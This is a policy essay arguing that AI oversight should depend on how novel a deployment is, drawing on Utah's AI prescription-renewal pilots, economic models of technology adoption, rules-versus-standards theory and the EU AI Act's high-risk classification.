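# Matching AI oversight to how novel a deployment is

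## What makes a deployment novel, and the two kinds of oversight

AI oversight is the set of requirements, tests and checks that regulators, developers and user organisations apply to an AI system before and during its use. Many schemes give more scrutiny to systems that could do people more harm. Oversight could also depend on novelty, meaning how far a deployment falls outside the existing evidence about similar deployments. If many organisations already used AI for the same purpose and researchers had studied that use closely, the deployment would get a fixed list of requirements. A use with no such history would start small and expand as evidence came in.

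Regulators of genetically modified crops met this problem decades ago. In 1993 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, set out a concept of "familiarity". Most engineered organisms come from crops whose biology scientists understand well, so an assessor can draw on earlier experience with them. Familiarity describes what the assessor knows, and a familiar plant may still be a troublesome weed. Later OECD guidance lists familiarity alongside two other ideas: judging each case separately, and releasing an organism into the environment step by step.

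### The five elements of a deployment

A deployment is a particular AI model put to a particular use, in a particular setting, at a given scale and with given permissions. The OECD's crop assessors worked from a similar breakdown (organism, introduced trait, environment, intended application, and the interaction between them). For AI, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into the AI system, the task, the people doing it and the organisation around them. Scale and permissions should be separate items because either can change while everything else stays the same.

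The model is the exact version of the trained system that is running. A supplier can replace it with one that makes different mistakes, while staff use the same screen and the same patients write in. Error rates from the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one, though the two may be similar.

The use is the task the AI performs. In the US state of Utah, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. Under its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's chatbot may renew medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but it may not issue new prescriptions or alter a treatment plan. Letting the same model start patients on drugs would be a new use, because starting a drug takes a diagnosis, while renewing one involves finding out whether anything has changed.

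Setting covers the people a system serves and the records and staff around it. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered requiring access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider as well. The database shows that a prescription exists, but a health record may also include last month's kidney test, so the same model doing the same task would have a different chance of catching a problem if it had access to that record.

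Scale is the number of people or decisions a system reaches. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates harm per use from exposure, the amount of use. In its case study on chatbots and self-harm, estimated incidents rise between two dates, but use rises much faster, so estimated harm per use falls. Scale also matters because a small trial can miss rare faults that would occur many times in a large deployment. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a one-in-forty chance of appearing in a trial of 250 patients, but would occur about 100 times in a million cases.

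Permissions are what the system may do before a person approves it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a useful notation here. P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the expected severity of that harm. If harm comes only through failures, then for each case:

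expected harm = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Suppose a model wrongly renews one prescription in 100, and a reviewing doctor catches nine in ten of those errors. One wrong renewal in every 1,000 prescriptions then reaches a patient. Without the doctor, the rate rises tenfold to one in 100, although the model is just as accurate. Accuracy tests estimate only P(F), the model's failure rate, so a change in permissions can put even a thoroughly tested model in a situation the evidence doesn't cover.

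A deployment can also be novel because it combines familiar elements in a new way. *Useful models for biotechnology hazard identification*, a critique of the OECD concept, similarly argues that there is no such thing as familiarity with the environment when assessors try to identify what a modified organism might do to an ecosystem. Long experience with the crop does not fill that gap. A model's record at one hospital likewise does not prove that it is safe at another, though the gap is probably smaller because hospitals resemble each other more than ecosystems do.

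### Novelty and severity

Novelty depends on how much people know about a deployment, and severity depends on how bad its failures could be. Research on risk perception has long separated similar dimensions. A table from the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1987 article on the subject, reproduced in Sacramento State's *Honors 101* course notes, groups new risks with risks unknown to science on one dimension, and dread with fatal consequences and catastrophe on the other. Genetically engineered food is an example of an unknown risk and bees are an example of a known one, while nuclear power evokes more dread than X-rays. Slovic was describing perceptions, which can differ greatly from the evidence, but the same separation works for AI deployments.

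| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Drafting notes and letters that a clinician checks | Flagging possible brain haemorrhages on CT scans |
| **Novel** | Issuing first prescriptions for acne creams | Renewing prescriptions for chronic illness with no doctor's approval |

Drafting is a familiar use of AI in healthcare. The *Healthcare AI* slides, which Utah officials prepared for the state's medical licensing board, list note-taking and paperwork among the benefits "available now", but only "when done well". The usual failure is a wrong or missing detail, and a clinician reads the text before it is used.

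The CT example, which comes from Gaube and colleagues, shows that high stakes alone do not make a deployment novel. Software highlights suspect regions of a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. Radiology departments have used such tools since the late 2010s. A missed bleed can still kill, even when the miss rate is known precisely, but knowing the rate makes it possible to set demanding fixed requirements, such as a minimum detection rate and a rule that a radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not.

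AI prescribing of acne creams is the reverse case. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that the company Nolla Health began in Utah in autumn 2026, in which an AI system issues first prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each day's cases afterwards. Later, a physician checks a weekly sample. The model and its use stay the same throughout, while the scale and the system's permissions change. The pilot has little precedent, but it covers only adults and topical treatments and excludes severe acne. Most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a cream that doesn't work. A few could be worse, if a blemish in the photograph were not acne.

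Doctronic's pilot belongs in the last cell, though strictly the cell describes where the pilot is heading. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. ABC News reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In March, eleven members of the medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions.

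The table is harder to apply to novel deployments, because judging stakes requires some idea of how a system fails, and for a novel deployment that idea is partly guesswork. Tight permissions help by putting some limit on the harm before anyone has measured the error rate. Nolla's system can choose only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. A second renewal pilot, run by the company Legion, covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars dose changes and controlled substances. The system must also pass the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

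*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) classifies uses of AI by their potential impact on people and matches each to a form of human control, such as a person who approves each decision or one who watches and can step in. Sorting uses by severity in this way helps determine how much control each one needs. Novelty is a separate measure of whether anyone knows enough to write down the right controls in advance.

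### New deployments and new harms

The word "novel" already has another meaning in AI safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. A model reaches the first when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the second when it can substitute for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

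In both phrases the adjective describes the weapon. Someone could seek help with either kind of weapon through an ordinary chat assistant, which is one of the most familiar AI deployments. Prescription renewal, by contrast, is a new deployment, but pharmacists have always had to watch for its likely harms (a bad interaction, a drug continued too long).

### A hospital in three steps

An imaginary hospital uses one language model, a system trained to read and write text, for three jobs. The model first drafts letters from clinicians' notes. A year later it also sorts incoming patient messages by urgency. Finally, it renews prescriptions without a doctor's signature. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two real hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, signed contracts with the state to test AI tools, though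 not necessarily these ones, and report back.

| Element | Letters | Message sorting | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One language model | Same | Same |
| Use | Draft letters from notes | Rank messages by urgency | Decide whether to renew a drug |
| Setting | Two outpatient clinics | Patient inbox for the whole hospital | Same inbox, plus medication records and a pharmacy link |
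| Scale | 300 a week | 5,000 a week | 400 a week |
| Permissions | Drafts only; a clinician edits and signs | Sets the order in which nurses read; nobody approves each ranking | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy with no doctor's signature |

The second step keeps the same model but changes everything else. The text now comes from worried patients instead of trained staff, and a message about chest pain can end up below forty questions about parking. How novel this step is depends on what other hospitals have measured and published.

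At the third step, the use and permissions change, the setting changes a little, and the scale falls. The second step also changes four elements, but there is much less evidence anywhere about the result of the third, so counting changed elements is a poor way to measure novelty. Doctronic's pilot would provide some of the missing evidence. Its use is the same as at the third step, and its permissions will be too once doctors stop approving each order, but its model and setting are different.

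### Two regimes and two errors

An overseer using a fixed checklist writes the requirements in advance and applies them to every deployment in a class. This suits routine deployments, meaning those where people already know how the system fails, and how often, well enough to set fixed requirements. For the hospital's letters, the checklist might require that a clinician signs each one, that patient data stays on approved systems, and that someone audits a monthly sample. *AI Harmonics* (2025) criticises the many frameworks that apply the same generic fairness or privacy checks to every application, whatever the domain or the severity of harm. This is mostly an objection to overly broad classes, since letters and brain scans can each have their own checklist.

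Under staged oversight, an overseer lets a deployment grow in steps, approving each step only after reviewing evidence from the one before. Utah's agreement with Legion works this way. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the pharmacy receives anything, and the required rate of agreement with the system is more than 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the fact, when the required rate is 99%, and then move to monthly random samples. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state negotiates terms case by case. It also expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, along with how often they disagree with one another, without which the first rate is hard to interpret.

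A deployment becomes less novel as evidence about it accumulates. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the pilot's first five months, and doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, but in January the pilot had produced none. If enough good evidence accumulates, somebody can eventually write a checklist for renewals.

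Classifying a deployment as routine or novel determines whether it gets the checklist or staged oversight, and the classification can be wrong in either direction. Missed novelty means classifying a novel deployment as routine. The hospital would make this error if it used the letters checklist for message sorting because the model and supplier were the same. The deployment could pass these checks because data stays on approved systems, a nurse eventually reads every message, and the monthly audit finds the wording accurate. But no item on the checklist measures how often the model ranks an urgent message near the bottom.

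The opposite error is a false alarm, where a routine deployment is classed as novel. For example, a neighbouring hospital might want to use the same version of the letter-drafting tool in similar clinics, and its committee might put the tool through months of staged review that reveal nothing new. Which error is worse depends largely on the stakes.

Both definitions depend on the evidence available when the decision was made. A wrongly classed message sorter is a case of missed novelty even if it runs for years without hurting anybody. When a CT tool misses bleeds at its known rate, there is no classification error. A hospital that looks for missed novelty only in its incident reports will therefore overlook some cases and wrongly count others.

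## Whether to divide oversight by novelty

Using two regimes requires classifying each deployment, and the classification can be wrong. A single regime would avoid this problem, so the division needs a justification. The oldest justification comes from legal economics and concerns cost.

### When a checklist pays for itself

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "A radiologist must read every scan" is a rule, while "hospitals must take reasonable care when they use AI on scans" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference largely as one of timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court settles what a standard requires afterwards, for the case in front of it. Rules therefore take more work to create, because lawmakers have to do the research in advance, but they are easier to use. Under a standard, each hospital has to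 work out what reasonable care means, and a judge may have to work it out again.

Lawmakers do the research for a rule once, but the saving recurs every time someone applies it. That favours rules for conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case. If the conduct is rare or varied, lawmakers spend money answering questions that will seldom come up.

Suppose a checklist for letter-drafting tools costs $200,000 to research and write, and $500 to apply to each hospital. Reviewing a hospital's tool from scratch costs $8,000. Each use of the checklist saves $7,500, so it pays for itself at the 27th hospital. For 300 hospitals, the checklist costs $350,000 and separate reviews cost $2.4 million. But if only four hospitals in the country let AI renew prescriptions, a checklist for renewals would cost $202,000 and four separate reviews would cost $32,000.

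Those figures hold only if the checklist fits every hospital. Suppose one hospital in ten uses its tool in a way the checklist's writers did not foresee, and each mismatch costs $50,000 in harm or wasted work that a separate review would have prevented. Mismatches then cost an average of $5,000 per hospital, the saving falls to $2,500, and the checklist breaks even only at the 80th hospital. If one hospital in five is a mismatch, the average cost is $10,000, which is more than the checklist saves, so no number of hospitals would make it worthwhile. The deployments therefore have to be common, fail in similar ways, and keep doing so long enough for the savings to cover the checklist's cost, which recurs every year if the checklist goes out of date annually.

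For a novel deployment, spending the $200,000 might not get lawmakers an answer at all. They can pay to collect existing evidence about letter-drafting tools, but there could be no data on the error rate of unsupervised AI renewals until somebody had run some.

Under staged oversight, a company knows the requirements in advance, whereas a court applying what Kaplow calls a standard usually decides what the law required after the harm has happened. Legion, the company testing psychiatric refills in Utah, knew before it started how often doctors had to agree with its system. Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, and the Utah terms show why that helps. They are as detailed as any checklist, but officials wrote them for one deployment and set a separate condition for each step. Setting the terms in advance avoids much of the uncertainty of an ordinary standard.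 Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It uses the term "principles" instead of "standards", and one example is a requirement that systems be "safe and secure". Companies decide how to meet a principle, and a regulator judges whether they have.

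Rules are easier to check and cheaper to enforce than principles, and companies know what is required of them. But a regulator has to know what good behaviour looks like before writing a rule. Rules about a fast-moving technology go out of date, and companies may comply only superficially or exploit loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during the official test but polluted on the road. Principles last longer and leave companies free to invent better safety measures. But they cost more to enforce, can lead to arbitrary decisions, and blur responsibility, since the company partly decides what its own duty is.

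Schuett and colleagues choose between principles and rules by asking how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows which specific behaviour would reduce it. Answering these two questions is close to judging how novel a deployment is. The researchers also ask how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests diverge from the public's. The last question has no simple answer, because a company with bad incentives will interpret a principle in its own favour but will also game a rule.

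They then apply the questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper. Some could become fairly specific rules at once. One is sharing information about models, because regulators already know what information they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Another is reporting ordinary software flaws, where procedures can copy existing "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for finding them. Rules on security measures could be moderately specific. Requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, because in 2024 there was no settled best practice for such tests.

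Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles and make them more specific as good practice emerges. They expect regulators to be able to judge a company's safety measures before they can design their own. That depends on close supervision, since regulators would otherwise have only the company's word that it was following a principle. Schuett and colleagues therefore also want regulators to have access to company information and to hire experts urgently.

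Oversight does not always move from principles to rules as it matures. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators are starting with less expertise than the industry. Even so, the nuclear case is a reason not to treat a long list of rules as proof that anyone understands the risk.

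Schuett and colleagues decide separately for each requirement how specific to be, and an overseer dividing deployments by novelty should probably do the same. A hospital's prescription-renewal system may be novel, but people already know how to keep patient data on approved computers. That requirement can be fixed from the first day, while the number of patients grows in stages. A novel deployment would then get staged oversight in addition to whatever fixed requirements already make sense.

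Principles leave one gap, because a duty to be safe does not limit how many people a system reaches while its developer is still learning how to make it safe. Economists have modelled the separate question of how fast to expand.

### How fast to adopt something nobody understands

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and for their main results Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage is at least as large as the technology's benefits.

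Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if disaster strikes

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it were going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the future output the sector could have had by returning to the old technology, plus any amount by which damage exceeds output from then on.

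In an invented example, the old technology produces 100 a year and the new one 125, so switching gains 25 a year. In a sector that gets stuck, the damage is one and a half times the output. With a discount rate of 5%, and growth of 1% for the old technology and 3% for the new, the loss is 100/0.04 + 62.5/0.02, or 5,625. If μ is 20%, λ is 0.1 a year and η is one half, the right-hand side is about 56. This is more than the gain of 25, so the sector should wait. After ten years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8.4%. If output has stayed the same, the right-hand side is about 24, so the sector should switch.

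If the new technology grows at 4% instead of 3%, the loss rises to 8,750 and the right-hand side after ten years is about 37, so the sector should keep waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that it can be right to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster worse and makes a short delay matter less compared with the benefits still to come. It also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which favours switching, but this effect can outweigh the others only over short periods.

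In the model, the best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this. If the government cannot set them, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

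Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn equally fast whether one sector or every sector has adopted the technology. They assume this mainly for simplicity, though they argue that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans assumes instead that regulators learn from real use. Under that assumption, delay postpones the benefits without revealing the harms, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain summary of the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the real market.

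A third model, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), covers testing before release for algorithms whose effects on outsiders are very uncertain. In this model, neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself. When tests are cheap, compulsory testing comes close to the best outcome if developers must also pay for the harm their algorithms do. An earlier version (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) found that liability by itself was not enough either, but that combining it with testing worked even when developers' liability was capped.

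Liability and required testing might need each other. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a product with a one-in-twenty chance of doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, but the company can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000. If it expects a profit of $2 million, it will release the product. A trial on 5% of the users would cut the possible damage to $5 million, which the company could pay in full. Liability then gives the company a reason to act on a bad result. If it were only required to run the trial, it could release the product anyway.

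Where harm is uncertain, Acemoglu and Lensman would slow adoption, while Gans would usually speed it up. They disagree mostly because their models use different assumptions about learning and reversibility, so the right advice may differ between deployments.

Prescription renewal fits Gans's assumption that learning requires real use. Utah could have waited for years without finding out how often doctors would disagree with Doctronic's chatbot. But it didn't need to enroll every patient in the state to find out. When harms show up in individual cases, a few hundred cases can reveal a common fault while the overseer can still stop. Staged oversight combines Gans's need for real use with Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual path. Its small first stage also resembles the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues would require.

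Staged oversight offers much less protection in education. Gans expects only real use to reveal some harms, including disruption to schooling, and Acemoglu and Lensman use language models in secondary schools as their example of something that may be impossible to roll back. A pilot in one school can show whether pupils there learn less, but not what happens to exams, homework and employers' expectations when every school has the technology. By the time a stage is large enough to reveal that kind of harm, it may be too late to reverse it. Slower growth may not help if nothing becomes visible at a small scale.

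All three models are theoretical, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution because their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The models are more useful for identifying what a decision depends on than for calculating how many months a stage should last.

### Sorting by severity alone

A simpler scheme would ignore novelty and sort deployments by how much harm they could do, which is what people ultimately care about. If nobody knows how a system fails, an assessor can assume a fairly high failure rate and put the system in a higher tier. Tiers based on harm are also easier to write into law, because a legislature can name fields such as medicine or policing, whereas the evidence about a deployment changes every month.

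Two deployments can have the same expected harm and still need different oversight. Suppose two prescribing systems will each handle 10,000 cases. Long experience shows that the first makes an error in 1% of cases. The second is new. There is a 90% chance that its error rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%, which also averages 1%. An assessor who looks only at expected harm would expect 100 errors from each and put them in the same tier.

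Suppose both systems start with a trial of 500 cases. The familiar system makes about five errors, as expected, and then about 95 more after the trial. The new system will probably make either at most one error or about 45, so the overseer will almost certainly learn which kind of system it is. If the overseer stops the bad kind, the new system's expected errors over the whole deployment fall from 100 to about 14. The trial is nearly useless for the familiar system, whose patients would be better protected by a fixed requirement, perhaps that a pharmacist checks certain drugs.

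The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model prefers to wait even though it is risk-neutral, because the harm may be irreversible and waiting brings information. The case for waiting therefore doesn't depend on a special fear of the unknown. The model's condition for switching also multiplies the probability of disaster by the size of the loss, so it depends on both how much is known and how severe the harm would be.

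Sorting by severity is still essential for deciding how strict a checklist should be and how small the first stage must be. If a new system's permissions let it do very little harm, as with a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, a staged review would probably take more effort than it was worth. Schuett and colleagues recommend a lighter regime for AI systems whose risks are "smaller and better understood", which they take to be the vast majority. But systems often meet only one of those two conditions, as the brain-scan and acne-cream tools do.

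### Staged oversight for everything

Developers update AI models so often that a routine deployment may not stay routine for long. One response is to put every deployment through staged oversight. Nobody would then miss a novel deployment by classing it as routine, and most arguments about the boundary between routine and novel would end.

Treating all deployments alike would leave less attention for the novel ones. For example, an agency with 6,000 staff hours a year and 100 deployments to oversee, ten of them novel, could spend 60 hours on each. If it instead spent ten hours on a checklist for each of the 90 routine deployments, it would have 510 hours for each novel one. Classifying all 100 deployments at 20 hours each would take 2,000 hours, but that would still leave 310 hours for each novel one. The advantage would vanish if classifying a deployment took almost as much work as reviewing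 it, or if the agency often misclassified deployments.

Delay also harms the public. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the reason to delay weakens as a disaster becomes less likely. If a hospital waits six months for a letter-drafting tool that hundreds of other hospitals already use safely, it loses the time the tool would have saved its clinicians, and the overseer learns almost nothing from the wait.

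Overseeing every deployment individually makes more sense where deployments are few and differ widely. Schuett and colleagues assume that only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator could get to know each of them, and they suggest placing some regulators permanently in those companies' offices. Regulators could not give thousands of hospitals and schools that much individual attention.

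Frequent updates are still a good reason to keep checking routine deployments. The checklist can include triggers, such as a new model version or a jump in complaints, that send a deployment back for classification or a fuller assessment. Reviewers then spend their time on deployments where something has changed.

### Relying on sector law and liability

Many AI deployments enter fields that already have regulators. Medical boards know more about dangerous prescriptions than a general AI office is likely to, and patients can sue over bad ones. One view is that a novelty test is therefore unnecessary, because existing law requires people to take proper care whatever technology they use.

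Liability gives the least guidance where a deployment is most novel. Courts apply broad standards of care after harm has occurred. For an established practice, a hospital can learn roughly what a judge will expect from earlier cases and professional guidelines. The first hospital to let AI renew prescriptions has no such cases. It might take too many risks because it expects to escape blame, or abandon a useful system because it fears a ruinous judgment.

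Some evidence for the second danger comes from research on medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, cited in Gans (2024), an earlier version of the paper on learning. Patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. But patent counts don't show whether the missing implants would have helped or hurt patients.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, emphasise the first danger. They argue that AI regulation has relied heavily on reacting after the event, and that foreseeable problems have harmed vulnerable people who had few or no ways to get redress. They would require quality checks before deployment. But their proposal covers high-risk AI, so by itself it supports sorting by severity rather than novelty. The narrower argument for novelty is that advance review matters most where past cases give companies and courts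 little guidance.

Sector law can also be too rigid, which is why Utah's pilots needed waivers. The staged conditions officials attached suggest a sensible compromise in which sector regulators keep their authority and run both regimes within their own fields. Liability would stay in force throughout, which Guerreiro and colleagues' results also support.

### Newcomers and old labels

A novelty test could protect established companies. A company whose product has been in hospitals for years can show a record, while a new competitor, perhaps with a better product, has to go through stages of oversight. Schuett and colleagues accept some regulatory uncertainty because they assume that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with it, but a company with twelve employees may run out of money during a six-month review.

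Novelty depends on the evidence about similar deployments, whoever produced it, which partly answers this objection. If hospitals have published good studies of letter-drafting tools, a new company selling a similar tool for the same use should be able to rely on them and go straight to the checklist. It would still have to show that its own model makes errors at a similar rate, but a short test might be enough. This answer fails if the evidence is secret, because an established company that keeps its error rates to itself would be the only one able to prove that the use is routine. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows comparison with an already assessed system, which raises the same worry if only the original developer has access to the assessment. Overseers who want competition therefore have to make companies publish results, as Utah expects its pilots to do, and keep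 the first stages small and cheap.

Novelty tests can also favour a worse product over a better one. An old system with a known error rate of 5% might pass a checklist while a new one with a probable error rate of 1% waits for review. To prevent this, the checklist has to include a maximum error rate, so that an old product can fail it. Each staged review should also compare the new system with what people would otherwise use, because patients who wait for it may be relying on something worse.

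Dividing oversight by novelty also tempts suppliers to make new products sound old. A supplier could describe the hospital's message sorter as another "communication tool", hoping to get the checklist for letters. Severity tiers create a similar temptation to describe a product as harmless. The problem is worse when companies classify their own products. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critique of the EU's risk-based law, objects that the law leaves many critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight.

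A claim that a deployment is routine can at least be checked, because it implies that evidence exists. The overseer can go through the elements one by one, asking who has run this model, for this use, in a similar setting, at this scale and with these permissions, and how often it failed. The supplier of the message sorter could show many results for letters but none for ranking.

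## Classifying by legal category, computing power or change

The main AI laws do not require suppliers to show results from similar deployments. Officials instead classify AI by things that are easier to check, such as the purpose the supplier declares, the computing power used to train the model, or whether anyone has changed the system since its last assessment. These sometimes coincide with novelty, but a hospital can put an old model to an unprecedented use without changing most of them.

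### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest requirements for AI systems on those it classes as "high-risk". A system enters this class in one of two ways. Either it is, or is part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing, border control and essential services.

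Neither group has to meet the requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated.

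The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. They are the same for the first system of its kind as for the hundredth. Companies can volunteer for a supervised trial called a regulatory sandbox, but they aren't required to, even when their system is novel.

Whether a system has a listed use depends on its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (the company supplying the system under its own name) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this test. They are not binding, and the final version should be out by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

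The draft would make it harder to disguise a listed use. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the sales examples showed recruiters ranking job applicants. The Commission would also assess linked components together, so a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a high-risk task among several AI agents.

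Under the same draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list. A recruitment tool that suggests a shortlist to a manager and one that rejects applicants by itself are both on the list and face the same requirements, including human oversight. This prevents a provider from avoiding the rules by adding a person who approves everything. But it also means that the classification stays the same when a system's permissions change, even though years of results from the first tool might be poor evidence about the second.

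The list is exhaustive, so it leaves out any use its writers did not think of, however little anyone knows about that use. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only if they fall within the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Adding a use outside those areas would need new legislation. Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission has to consider how widely people use the AI or are likely to, how bad the harm could be, and whether there are already reports of harm. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

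Some of those factors concern what could happen, so the Commission need not wait for an accident. But it will have more evidence once a use is common. By then, the deployment may be less novel, and early users will have gone through the period of greatest uncertainty without the high-risk requirements.

### Exemptions that providers give themselves

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough:

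- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or work performance.

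Providers apply the conditions themselves. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a power to "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. A provider must document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can demand to see it.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples. An AI system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt, because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information before deciding. An AI system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefits is high-risk, even though a person investigates each flag. Being flagged can delay or suspend someone's benefits, so the AI has already influenced the outcome.

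This is a sensible way to separate important tools from minor ones, but it measures influence over a decision. A summariser might have a new fault, such as dropping any symptom a patient mentions only once. None of the four conditions requires the provider to measure how often that happens, or check whether busy officials still open the full reports. If they don't, the summary influences the decision much more than the exemption assumes.

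The July amendment also reduced what the public can learn about these exemptions. Providers still have to register exempt systems in an EU database and name the condition they rely on. They no longer have to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, which the original Act required and the European Union deleted to reduce paperwork. A rival company or a patients' group will be able to see that a provider called its system "preparatory", but will have to persuade an authority to ask the provider for its reasons.

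### Changes to an existing system

Providers classify a system before selling it, but may need to classify it again if it changes. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment. Changes the provider described in advance, such as monthly retraining within stated limits, do not require one.

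This test comes closest of any in the Act to detecting novelty, because it compares the current system with the assessed version. But it applies only to systems already in the high-risk class, and a system can be moved to an unfamiliar setting without being modified.

A separate rule covers organisations that turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Suppose a school buys a chatbot to help with homework and then uses it to decide which pupils to admit. The school becomes the provider, with a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original supplier must give it technical documentation, access for testing and information about known ways the system fails. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to the supplier, which may never have tested the chatbot on admissions, but it could leave the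 organisation with the most novel use knowing the least about the system.

Wider use alone does not make an existing AI system subject to the European Union's high-risk requirements. Systems on the market before the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU clarified in July that the exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool that one company uses in November 2027 could therefore spread to 5,000 companies by 2029 without having to meet the requirements, as long as its design stayed the same.

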